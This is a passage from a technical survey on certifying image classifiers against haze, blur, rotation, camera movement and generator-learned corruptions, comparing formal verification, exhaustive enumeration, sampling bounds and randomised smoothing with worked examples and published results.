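Paterson and colleagues proved results only for haze, and only on the smallest networks. These were 1A and 1B, which are about 82% and 85% accurate on signs, and 4A and 4B, which are 49% and 47% accurate on CIFAR-10. An engineer would choose 3A or 3B to read signs, but every result for those two comes from halving with tests, so their curves may miss failures like the truck's.

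Running time is one reason for the limits. The guide to Contextual Robustness warns that formal verification takes much longer than testing and recommends using a subset of the pictures. The code also stops with an error if a single query times out, so one hard picture can halt the analysis.

A search can still bound the failure radius when some queries time out. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues searched for the failure radius of pixel boxes on 12 classifiers of handwritten digits. When a query timed out, they kept the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius with a counterexample, and reported the gap between them. Timeouts or crashes widened this gap in only 61 of 2,301 cases.

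They also ran queries for two different radii at once. A proof for the larger radius makes the query for the smaller one unnecessary, and a counterexample for the smaller radius makes the query for the larger one unnecessary. This cut the average time per picture from about 2.7 hours to 1.9 hours. The same method works for severities, where each query should be much quicker because it has only one input.

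DeepCert's code could also narrow its search faster. When Marabou finds a counterexample, its severity is often well below the top of the range tested, but the code lowers the upper end of the interval only to the midpoint. In the example network, the query for 0 to 0.5 might return a failure at 0.2. The search could then use 0.2 as the new upper end, but DeepCert would use 0.5 and try 0.25 next.

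Newer verifiers could probably extend the proofs to better classifiers. Brückner and Lomuscio's queries on ResNet18, described earlier, also had severity as their only input, and ResNet18 is far larger than 1A or 4A.

### Proof by trying every picture

Testing every possible brightness shift proves robustness because stored pixels have only 256 levels, and the same idea works for other effects. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, finds the settings at which at least one stored value changes, called critical parameter values. Any setting between two neighbouring critical values produces a picture that the critical values already produce. The table gives the number of settings for a 224 by 224 pixel picture and the average time to test them all on VGG-19, a large image classifier, using a laptop with a graphics processor.

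| Effect | Range | Settings to test | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging blur | Squares 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 1.4 s |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5 s |
| Contrast | Gain 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 s |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 715 s |

VeriVis needs no access to the network's weights, so Pei and colleagues could use it on commercial image recognition services from Google, Microsoft and others. Each query cost $0.001, so testing every contrast setting for one photograph would have cost about $33, and they tried only effects with few settings.

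Averaged across four effects, MobileNet kept its original answer at every setting for 31.7% of 100,000 photographs, although it classifies 70.7% of them correctly when they are unaltered. Wrong answers also counted if they stayed the same, so the share that the network got right and kept right may be smaller than 31.7%.

Pei and colleagues also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a search that follows the network's gradients. But this figure counts every failing brightness level, and one is enough to refute robustness for a photograph, so we can't tell from it on how many photographs the gradient search missed every failure.

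Their fog test blurred a fixed fog mask by different amounts, which doesn't reproduce fog of increasing density. The haze formula suits enumeration better. As white haze thickens from ε = 0 to ε = 1, a value that starts at level X rises to 255, so its stored level changes 255 − X times. Values that start at the same level change together. Adding up 255 − X for all 256 starting levels gives

255 + 254 + … + 1 + 0 = 32,640

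White haze can therefore turn a photograph of any size into at most 32,641 different pictures, including the original. Testing them all on VGG-19 would take a little over three minutes at the 5.9 milliseconds per picture that Pei and colleagues measured. This would prove robustness to haze for accurate networks such as 3A, which DeepCert's formal method did not cover. In the example network, the pixel starts at level 51, so there are 205 pictures to test. The classifier fails on the 21 pictures with levels from 82 to 102.

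Such a proof holds only if the classifier receives values rounded to 256 levels after the haze. It also relies on all pixels having the same severity. If each pixel has its own distance, values that start at the same level no longer change together, and a small colour picture can have up to 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 changes. Checking that many is still feasible for a small network, but the number grows with picture size. Combining effects multiplies the counts, so uniform haze with nine sizes of blur needs about 294,000 runs.

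Enumerating nine fixed sizes of square blur also proves nothing about the blurs in between, which occur because a lens goes out of focus gradually.

### Search first, prove afterwards

Many verifiers start with a quick search for counterexamples, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. According to the tool descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If none fails, it tries a coarse calculation, then a more precise one, and finally an exact one where possible. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* starts from one random picture in the set and takes ten steps in directions that reduce the margin. If this finds no failure, it begins splitting.

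*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) measured the time saved by searching for counterexamples before attempting a proof, using 512 pictures of handwritten digits and a pixel-box radius of 0.1. The quick search found counterexamples for 40% of the pictures, and the average time per picture fell from 1.21 seconds with proof methods alone to 0.22 seconds with the search first. If every picture took equally long to process, skipping 40% of the proofs would save at most 40% of the time, so the pictures with counterexamples were probably the slow ones.

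For haze or another effect with one severity, a sensible order of work for each picture is:

1. Run the classifier on the clear picture, and stop if the answer is wrong.
2. Run it at several hundred severities from 0 to the required bound p, and note the lowest one that fails.
3. Ask a verifier to prove the range from 0 to just below that severity, or from 0 to p if nothing failed.
4. If the verifier finds an earlier failure, repeat step 3 below it. If it times out, try a shorter range and report both the largest severity with a proof and the smallest known failure.

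On the example network, testing severities in steps of 0.01 finds a failure at 0.15, where the margin is exactly zero. One query then proves that there are no failures from 0 to 0.149. DeepCert, which repeatedly halves the search interval, needed nine queries to reach a similar answer.

Engineers don't always need the exact failure severity. Bosman and colleagues argue that a pass or fail at a preset radius doesn't show how close each picture came to failing, and that nobody may know in advance which radius is acceptable. But for haze, the lowest visibility and longest distance in the operational design domain determine p. A single proof up to p is then enough to establish safety for that picture, and the failure severity is mainly useful for comparing classifiers or studying the pictures that fail.

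Those failing pictures can also help improve the classifier. Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16, another large classifier, on altered pictures that had fooled it. The number of failures on ten test photographs fell by up to 60%, even when the retraining pictures came from other photographs. However, retraining changes the network's weights, so every earlier proof has to be run again.

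## Statistical guarantees over a range of severities

When a verifier runs out of time on a network, an engineer can still get a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Testing the network at randomly drawn severities gives an upper bound on the share of the range where it fails. Randomised smoothing instead replaces the network with a vote of its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the picture. Smoothing covers every severity up to a bound, as a proof does, but its guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network.

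### Sampling without a failure

Suppose a classifier fails on a share q of the severities between 0 and p. A severity drawn at random from that range passes with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an engineer tests n samples and sees no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failing share is at most roughly 3/n, because a larger share would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The limit is 0.99% for 300 samples and 0.1% for 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the same 3/n rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen.

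The number of samples depends on neither the size of the network nor the number of effects. Random mixtures of haze, blur and contrast need the same 300 runs as haze alone, whereas each added effect multiplies the work of a verifier that splits severity ranges. For uniform white haze alone, sampling is weaker than testing every stored picture the haze can produce, which amounts to a proof.

Sampling easily misses narrow failures. If the classifier fails on 0.1% of the range, 300 samples all miss the failure with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The statistical claim would still be true, because it allows up to 1% of the range to fail, but the classifier would not be robust across the whole range. Finding this failure with 95% probability takes 2,995 samples.

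For haze up to p = 0.5, such a window is 0.0005 wide. If it starts at ε = 0.2 and the sign is 20 m away, the classifier fails only when visibility is between about 268 m and 269 m.

One failure in 300 samples raises the upper limit on the failing share to about 1.6%. That failure is also a counterexample, so the engineer can no longer claim robustness over the whole range. A claim about many pictures needs more samples per picture. To show with 95% confidence that the failing share is at most 1% for every one of the 4,110 speed signs in DeepCert's test set, the engineer needs about 1,130 samples per sign instead of 299.

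The engineer must also choose n before starting, because the formula doesn't hold if the results influence when sampling stops. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) uses a bound that stays valid whenever sampling stops, and applies it to rotation, colour shifts and Gaussian blur on large networks. This bound requires more samples than the fixed-n version, which already needs about 18,400 to estimate a failing share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

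### The choice of distribution

A "share of severities" depends on how the engineer draws them. The network that mistook a truck for an automobile did so at haze severities from 0.0723 to 0.15, which correspond to visibilities from about 800 m down to 370 m for an object 20 m away. If visibility can lie anywhere between 150 m and 1,000 m, this interval covers 29% of the severity range but 51% of the visibility range. The failure therefore looks almost twice as common if the engineer draws evenly from the visibilities rather than from the severities.

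Drawing test severities from local weather records would show how often the classifier is likely to fail in use, but could miss failures in rare conditions. If visibility falls below 200 m in 0.1% of the recorded hours, a classifier that always fails in such fog still has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests drawn this way. Sampling thick fog separately avoids this problem.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies networks that control robots from camera images. It specifies the exact distribution of camera movements. The camera tilts by up to 1° and shifts by up to 1 mm in each direction, with every value equally likely. The resulting guarantee doesn't apply to a camera tilted by 2°.

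If nobody can justify a particular distribution of severities, the cautious choice is the worst-case distribution. It puts all its weight on a severity where the classifier fails, if one exists, so the problem is again the verifier's original one of determining whether any severity in the range causes a failure.

### How a vote becomes a bound on haze

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier applies random amounts of an effect such as blur to many copies of the picture, runs the existing classifier on each copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. The method was first developed for random pixel noise. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) extended it to blur, brightness, contrast, shifts, rotation and resizing.

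They did not certify haze, but their argument applies to it because haze composes exactly, meaning that two layers of the same colour equal one thicker layer. A layer with ε = 0.2 followed by one with ε = 0.5 lets through 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the sign's light, the same as a single layer with ε = 0.6. Thicknesses add when measured as t = −ln(1 − ε), which equals 3d/V for a sign at distance d in visibility V.

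A certificate for one clear photograph takes four steps:

1. Make 100,000 copies and add haze of random thickness to each. Draw the thickness from an exponential distribution with mean 0.5, in which thin haze is the most common.
2. Count the votes. Suppose 90,300 copies get the correct class. A standard statistical bound then gives 99.9% confidence that the true share of correct votes is at least 0.90, so the wrong classes together have at most 0.10.
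3. Consider the same photograph with real haze of thickness t. Its copies all have a total thickness of at least t. Among the clear photograph's copies, only a share exp(−2t) were that thick. These thick copies now make up the whole vote, so each counts exp(2t) times as much as before.
4. Assume the worst, that all the wrong votes came from thick copies. Their share grows from 0.10 to 0.10 × exp(2t). The correct class keeps its majority while this is below 0.5, which means t must be below 0.805.

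This thickness corresponds to ε = 0.55, so for a sign 20 m away, the vote returns the correct class in any fog with a visibility of at least 75 m. A correct share of 0.99 would extend the bound to ε = 0.86, or a visibility of about 31 m.

The method also handles haze with a different distance for each pixel, which is difficult for verifiers. The same calculation works because the extinction coefficients of two layers add up at any distance. But the voting classifier needs those distances for every picture. The haze it adds must also match the real fog's colour, or the two layers no longer combine into one.

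Brightness can change in either direction, so Li and colleagues draw the shifts from a bell curve centred on zero. If s is its standard deviation and P the lower bound on the correct share, the certified shift is

radius = s × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹(P) is the number of standard deviations below which a share P of the bell curve lies. With s = 0.4, covering shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction requires at least 84% of the votes.

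### Effects that don't compose exactly

Li and colleagues call an effect "resolvable" if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other setting. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squares of the widths add up, so a blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a blur of width 5. Brightness is too, but only if no pixel would go past either end of the scale. A pixel of 0.9 brightened by 0.2 is stored as 1, and darkening it by 0.2 then gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues' formula for brightness and contrast leaves out this clipping, so it doesn't describe an overexposed photograph.

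Rotations don't compose exactly, because a rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions and the software has to average its neighbours. Rotating by 15° twice therefore averages the pixels twice, instead of once for a single 30° rotation. Li and colleagues use a longer procedure for rotation and resizing. They choose several hundred angles across the range and calculate a limit on how much the picture at any angle in between can differ from the picture at the nearest chosen angle. At each chosen angle, they use a vote over copies with random pixel noise to calculate a radius of safe pixel changes. If the smallest radius exceeds this limit, the certificate covers every angle in the range. A small colour picture can need 556 angles with up to 10,000 noisy copies each, although most votes can stop early.

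The table shows 2021 results on 500 test pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each certificate has an error probability of 0.1%. The last column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures, where an ordinary ImageNet classifier scores 74.4%.

| Effect | Range | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures |
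|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Width up to 4 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 6 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Brightness | Shift of up to 0.4 | 87.0% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Rotation | Up to 30° either way | 63.6% | 30.4% | 46.2% |
| Resizing | Up to 30% either way | 58.8% | 26.4% | 50.8% |

Smoothing helps most with blur. The worst blur found in a search of the range reduced the ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 8.2%, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 51.6%. With resizing, the ordinary classifier kept 49.8% under the same kind of search and the smoothed one reached only 36.4%, so smoothing would reduce accuracy for an engineer concerned only with resizing.

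The team also tested smoothed classifiers on simulated fog, snow, frost and other corruptions at the highest severity. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.3% to 21.9% on ImageNet. These accuracies are not certified, because the classifiers had been smoothed against blur, brightness, contrast and shifts.

### One procedure for any combination

Li and colleagues derived a separate formula for each effect or combination. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) replaced these formulas with one numerical procedure for any combination of effects that composes exactly. The procedure calculates the fastest rate at which the correct class's share of the vote could fall as the effect gets stronger, whatever the original classifier. Adding up these rates from no effect to the required strength gives an upper limit on the total fall. If the share is guaranteed to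 stay above one half, the certificate covers every strength up to the required one.

In the haze example, the wrong share w grows at a rate of at most 2w per unit of thickness. At that rate, going from 0.10 to 0.50 takes 0.805 units of thickness, which matches the earlier result. For effects that are harder to analyse, the procedure estimates the rates from random samples, so the certificate also depends on how accurate those estimates are.

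The 2024 results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy was 69% for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, compared with 68% for TSS. For brightness shifts of up to 0.2 combined with moving the picture by up to 56 pixels, it was 46%, compared with 2% for TSS. Certified accuracy was only 6% when contrast, brightness and movement changed together. Korzh and colleagues explain that with wide contrast changes and movement, the random alterations can damage the copies so badly that the correct class often gets less than half the votes.

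The voting classifier also needs far more computation. With 1,000 copies per picture, Korzh and colleagues typically needed about 1,450 seconds for 500 pictures, or about three seconds each. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 m in that time. A real system would need fewer copies, a smaller network or faster hardware.

Fewer copies make the vote less reliable. The certificate applies to a vote among infinitely many copies. Near the edge of the certified range, the correct class may get barely more than half of those votes, so a vote among 1,000 copies could pick the wrong class.

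### Sampling for larger networks

Recent work applies sampling to networks with many outputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, studied segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They use conformal inference, a method that turns the ranking of past errors into a limit on future ones:

1. Run the network on several thousand randomly altered pictures and enclose the outputs in a region.
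2. Run it on 8,000 new altered pictures and record how far each output falls outside that region.
3. Widen the region by the second-largest of these distances.

With 99.7% confidence, the widened region contains the output for at least 99.9% of altered pictures. The sampling bound is the same as before, except that one of the 8,000 samples may fall outside the region. If 0.1% of all outputs lay outside, the chance of seeing at most one of them among 8,000 samples would be 0.3%. On three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, the analysis took 5.6 to 18.3 minutes on average.

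In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added a similar method to the verifier NNV and tried it on TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures. They used 9,230 samples for 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. All three properties they checked held, and each check took about two minutes. They note that the region may leave out some outputs, so the result is not a proof.

Those three properties concerned a pixel box of radius 1/255. Random samples from such a box usually look like faint speckle and are very unlikely to include the worst-case image. Sampling is more informative for haze, because 9,230 draws densely cover a single range of severities.

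Verifiers can also use sampling to tighten their bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that uses samples to estimate narrower ranges for the values inside the network, then uses those ranges to compute tighter linear bounds on each ReLU. With at least 99% confidence, it certified pixel changes up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by an earlier probabilistic method.

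A verifier can instead measure the failing share without sampling error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, cut the set of inputs into pieces, use a verifier to label pieces as wholly safe or wholly unsafe, and add up the probabilities of each kind. The small example network fails between ε = 0.15 and 0.25. If ε is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, cutting that range into five equal pieces proves three of them safe, so the safe share is at least 60%. Further cuts bring the lower and upper limits together at 80%. The engineer still has to choose the distribution, but the limits carry no error probability.

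### Proof, sampling and smoothing compared

| | Proof | Sampling, including conformal methods | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severities covered | Every one up to p | All but a small share, under a chosen distribution | Every one up to the certified radius |
| Error probability | None, apart from bugs and rounding | Chosen by the engineer, often 0.1% to 5% | Chosen by the engineer, 0.1% per picture in TSS |
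| Network size | 11.7 million parameters in the blur proofs on ResNet18 | Any network that can run thousands of times | Any network that can run thousands of times, such as ResNet-50 |
| Work before use | Seconds to hours per picture | Hundreds to thousands of runs per picture | 1,000 to millions of runs per picture |
| Extra cost in use | None | None | Many runs for every decision |
| Does it cover the deployed network? | Yes | Yes | Only if the voting classifier is the one deployed |

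The last row describes a practical obstacle for a team that already has a finished network. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothing an ordinary classifier tends to give poor accuracy, because the classifier has not learned to handle the random noise. Training it on noisy pictures helps, but the team then has a new network to test.

Error probabilities also build up over a test set. At 0.1% per picture, the chance that at least one of 500 certificates is wrong could be as high as 39%. Lowering the error probability to 0.0002% per picture keeps that chance below 0.1%. With 100,000 votes, this reduces the certified severity in the haze example only from 0.553 to 0.550.

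## Perturbations with no simple formula: camera movement, rendered scenes and learned generators

Haze, contrast and fading blur have formulas short enough to write as a layer in front of the classifier, but camera movement and snow on a road sign do not. When a camera moves ten centimetres to the left, near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones, and parts of the scene appear that were not in the original photograph. For such effects, the front part of the composed model can come from geometry, a reconstruction of the scene, or a neural network that imitates the effect. All three make verification harder than a haze layer does.

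### A pixel's path through a rotation

To rotate a picture, software works backwards. For the pixel a columns to the right of the centre and b rows below it, a rotation by the angle θ takes its value from the point

(a cos θ + b sin θ, −a sin θ + b cos θ)

in the original picture. That point usually falls between four pixels. The software averages them, giving each a weight of (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance). As θ grows, the pixel's value therefore follows a continuous curve with a kink wherever the point passes from one group of four pixels to the next.

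A sideways shift is much simpler. Moving the picture by a fraction t of a pixel gives x + t(D − x), where D is a copy shifted by one whole pixel. This has the same form as the haze formula, so a linear layer can compute it exactly.

Rotating an image can raise a pixel's value and lower it again within a few degrees. In a black image with a white horizontal line, one pixel thick, in the row above the centre, the pixel 10 columns to the right of the centre starts out black. After a rotation by θ, it takes its value from a point 10 sin θ rows above the centre. It brightens as that point approaches the line, is fully white at 5.7°, and is black again at 11.5°.

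### Straight limits with a correction

Verifiers work well with straight lines, so the usual approach is to enclose each pixel's curve between a line above it and a line below it. The best-known method is DeepG, by Balunović and colleagues. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works. For the upper line, the steps are:

1. Rotate the picture by several sample angles and record the pixel's value at each.
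2. Find the straight line that lies on or above every sample and is closest to them on average.
3. Calculate the fastest rate at which the gap between the curve and the line can change.
4. Cut the range of angles into short pieces and measure the gap in the middle of each. Add the rate times half the piece's width, and raise the line by the largest result.

The last two steps are necessary because the curve may rise above the line between samples. Suppose the range in the example is 0° to 12° and the samples are at 0°, 4°, 8° and 12°, where the pixel's values are 0, 0.70, 0.61 and 0. The best line falls from 0.79 at 0° to 0.52 at 12°. The samples miss the peak at 5.7°, where the curve is 0.34 above the line. The gap can change by at most 0.197 per degree. With pieces 1° wide, the method raises the line by 0.39, and with pieces 0.1° wide it raises it by 0.35. Both corrections are slightly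 larger than the gap, so the raised line is a safe limit.

The corrected line is sound but not very informative, because a single straight line can't follow a curve that rises and then falls. Its average height over the range is about 1, so it rules out no more than the fact that a pixel can't be brighter than white.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines above the curve and two below, with the same kind of correction. In the example, one upper line can follow the rise and the other the fall, which cuts the enclosed area by about half. This works best for curves with one sharp peak and helps less for curves with several peaks, where the lines flatten out.

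The test used 50 pictures of handwritten digits, with a time limit of 30 minutes per picture. For a small convolutional network and rotations of up to 10°, the number of proofs rose from 10 with single lines to 24 with pairs of lines. For enlargement by up to 1.3 times, it rose from none to five.

Their results also show that some counterexamples aren't real sheared digits. For a two-layer network and a small shear (a sideways slant), the verifier reported counterexamples for 40 of the 50 pictures when it used single lines. With pairs of lines, it reported them for only 37 and proved the other 13 robust. So for at least three pictures, the counterexamples found with single lines fit between the lines, but no shear produces them. Anyone using the verifier should apply the real rotation or shear at the reported setting and run the network on the result before treating a counterexample as a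 failure of the classifier.

### Cutting the range of angles

Another option is to keep single lines and cut the range into pieces, with a separate proof for each. If the example's range is cut at 5.7° and 11.5°, the pixel's curve differs from a straight line by less than 0.002 on each of the three pieces.

Batten and colleagues argue against relying on this, because each piece needs its own run of the verifier and its own set of lines. Cohen and colleagues made both steps much faster with their program, Super-DeepG. The best line through a set of samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could be moved closer to them. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample in turn with a direct formula, for all pixels at once on a graphics processor. It also computes the correction in one pass over equal pieces, whereas DeepG repeatedly subdivides the worst piece.

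The table gives their results for 100 handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way. The network classifies 98 of them correctly when they are upright, so 98 is the most any method could prove.

| Method | Width of each piece | Digits proved | Time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG, single lines | 6° | 86 | 48 s |
| Batten and colleagues, pairs of lines | 6° | 91 | 28 s |
| Super-DeepG, single lines | 6° | 86 | 1.1 s |
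| DeepG, single lines | 1° | 98 | 211 s |
| Super-DeepG, single lines | 1° | 98 | 0.4 s |

Cutting more finely helped more than fitting the lines better. The times aren't strictly comparable, because DeepG ran on a CPU and the time for the pairs of lines comes from the earlier publication. Some of the 526-fold speed-up over DeepG is therefore due to the hardware.

Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces doesn't make up for the precision lost when a method gives each pixel a separate range and drops its dependence on the angle. Cohen and colleagues tested one such method, FGV, on small colour photographs rotated by up to 10° either way. Even with pieces of 0.000002°, or ten million per photograph, it verified only 23 of 100 photographs, at 443 seconds each. Super-DeepG verified 65 at 1.9 seconds each, with pieces 1° wide. FGV does much better on networks trained specifically for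 it, where it matches Super-DeepG on digits and is far faster.

Larger pictures remain difficult to verify. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG proved a network robust to rotations of up to 5° for 18 of 100 photographs. Airbus and ONERA want to verify networks that find the runway during landing, but the method so far covers only classification.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to avoid some of the repeated work. A verifier carries each set of pictures through the network layer by layer, and sets that barely overlap at the input often end up one inside the other in later layers. Once the verifier has proved that everything in the larger set gets the correct answer, it can stop early for the smaller one. In a five-layer digit network, the set for pictures with an arbitrary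 patch of 2 by 2 pixels lay inside the set for a pixel box of radius 0.1 in 61% of cases after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. The method also sped up verification for geometric changes.

### When the camera itself moves

Rotating a flat picture imitates a camera rolling about its line of sight. If the camera moves forward or to one side, the change in the image depends on the distance to each object, so the perturbation model needs a three-dimensional description of the scene.

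MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks in the yearly verifier contest, uses indoor scenes recorded as dense point clouds. Its designers project each cloud into 32-by-56-pixel images as the camera moves forward or turns, and classifiers sort these into 20 kinds of object. For each query, the designers record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier receives only those ranges, as Kaulen and colleagues describe.

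The camera movements are small, with radii such as 0.00001 m and 0.00025°. If the image spans 60° from left to right, a turn of 0.00025° shifts it by about 0.0002 of a pixel. Covering a turn of 1° either way would take 4,000 such queries side by side, and a movement of 10 cm either way would take 10,000.

In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute the possible pictures for much larger camera movements. They start from a Gaussian splat scene, a model built from photographs that represents a place as many thousands of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw a picture, the renderer finds each blob's position relative to the camera, flattens the blob onto the picture, calculates how strongly it covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Their program, AbstractSplat, follows the same steps but replaces single numbers with linear upper and lower limits,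 so the result holds for every camera position in a range.

One of the two steps that needed special treatment was the matrix inversion used to calculate a blob's coverage. It involves a division that gives very loose limits when the divisor can be close to zero. AbstractSplat replaces the inverse with a series of multiplications and additions, plus a limit on the remainder. In one example, this reduced the width of the limits from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by random sampling.

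The other difficult step is sorting the blobs by distance. If a movement can change which blob is in front, a program that sorts them has to allow for several orders at once and may count the same blob more than once. AbstractSplat instead checks, for each pair of blobs, whether one can hide the other. In a scene with three blobs, this lowered the upper limit on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

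In full scenes the limits are much looser. For a toy bulldozer and a camera movement of 10 cm, AbstractSplat took 45 minutes to compute limits for an 80 by 80 pixel picture. The average distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colour was 0.85, where 1.73 would cover the full range from black to white. Sampling random camera positions within the same range gave an average of 0.31. If the three colours contribute equally, 0.85 means each colour value can range over about half the brightness scale. A pixel box of that size has a radius of about 0.25, eight times the largest radius in common use.

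Splitting the camera movement into more pieces improves the result only gradually. In a scene with a pine tree, going from 100 to 200 pieces reduced the average distance from 0.47 to 0.41 but raised the running time from 48 to 82 minutes. In an airport scene with about 880,000 blobs, a single piece took 20 minutes.

Li and colleagues computed the pictures but didn't attach a classifier. Giving a verifier only a separate range for each pixel would cause the usual problem with pixel boxes, which ignore how pixels change together. However, AbstractSplat works out how each colour depends on the camera's position before it reduces the result to ranges. Passing that dependence on to the classifier, as Super-DeepG does for rotation, would probably give much better proofs.

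### Generators learned from pairs of pictures

There may be no scene model for snow or uneven fog, but there may be example pictures. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a neural network on pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered. The network, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns to produce the altered picture from the clean one and a short list of numbers called the latent vector, which accounts for differences between altered versions of the same picture, such as the amount of snow.

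For a clean picture x, the learned perturbation set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here G is the generator. Two other networks compute μ(x) and σ(x), the average and typical spread of the latent vector for this picture. The vector z measures the departure from the average, and δ is the radius of the ball of latent values that the proof must cover. The composed model is the generator followed by the classifier, with z as its only input.

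The radius δ limits how far z can move from 0, not how severe the change is. At z = 0 the generator produces its typical altered picture, which training doesn't force to be the clean one. A small δ may therefore cover only a narrow band of similar fogs and leave out both clear air and thick fog. With a single latent number, 38% of draws from a standard normal distribution lie within 0.5 of the centre, and 8% lie within 0.1. Each additional latent number lowers these shares.

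### Refining the limits on a sigmoid

Most image generators end in a layer of sigmoids, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keep every output between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues' generators have one sigmoid per pixel value, so 3,072 for a small colour image. A verifier can split a ReLU into two linear cases, but a sigmoid is curved, so no finite number of cases makes it linear. Earlier verifiers bounded each sigmoid between lines once and stopped without an answer if those bounds were too loose.

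Wu and colleagues refine the enclosure only where it has led to a false counterexample. Suppose a sigmoid's input v can be anywhere between 0 and 4. The straight line from (0, 0.5) to (4, 0.98) lies below the curve on this range, so it is a valid lower limit. The verifier might then report a counterexample with v = 1 and output 0.62, but the true output at v = 1 is 0.73. The method adds a new lower limit made of two segments, from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.73) and from there to (4, 0.98). This rules out the false counterexample and also raises the limit elsewhere, for example from 0.74 to 0.81 at v = 2.

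A limit with two segments behaves like a ReLU, so the verifier Marabou can process it. The program adds at most 30 such limits in the first round and doubles that maximum in each later round, because adding them all at once would overload the solver.

Refinement increased the provable radius moderately. For one fog generator and classifier on CIFAR-10, the average provable radius was 0.219 with linear limits alone, 0.273 when Marabou also split the ReLUs, and 0.287 with refinement. Refinement raised the average running time to 141 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for Marabou with splitting alone.

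The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified pictures they proved robust for each effect.

| Pictures | Effect | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | Scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
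| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows don't show which effect is the most dangerous, because each has its own generator and the same δ can mean a slight change in one and a large change in another. Brightness and contrast don't need a generator, since a linear layer represents them exactly without sigmoids. Generators are mainly useful for effects that vary across the picture, such as fog and snow, but the proofs for these soon failed as δ increased. Software produced the altered training pictures, so the fog generator learned from simulated fog.

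A person has to inspect each counterexample from a learned generator. It may be a realistic foggy version of the original that the classifier gets wrong, or a smear that shows only how badly the generator has learned that region. Wu and colleagues consider both useful, since a smear shows where the generator needs more training data.

In a test on digits, adding pictures from a generative model to the training data raised certified accuracy at δ = 0.1 from 62% to 87%. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than one percentage point.

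### A generator in place of a camera

A network that steers or brakes a vehicle processes a long series of images, and each decision affects what the camera captures next. Proving such a system safe requires a model that produces an image for any position of the vehicle. The composed model then takes the vehicle's state and the latent numbers as input.

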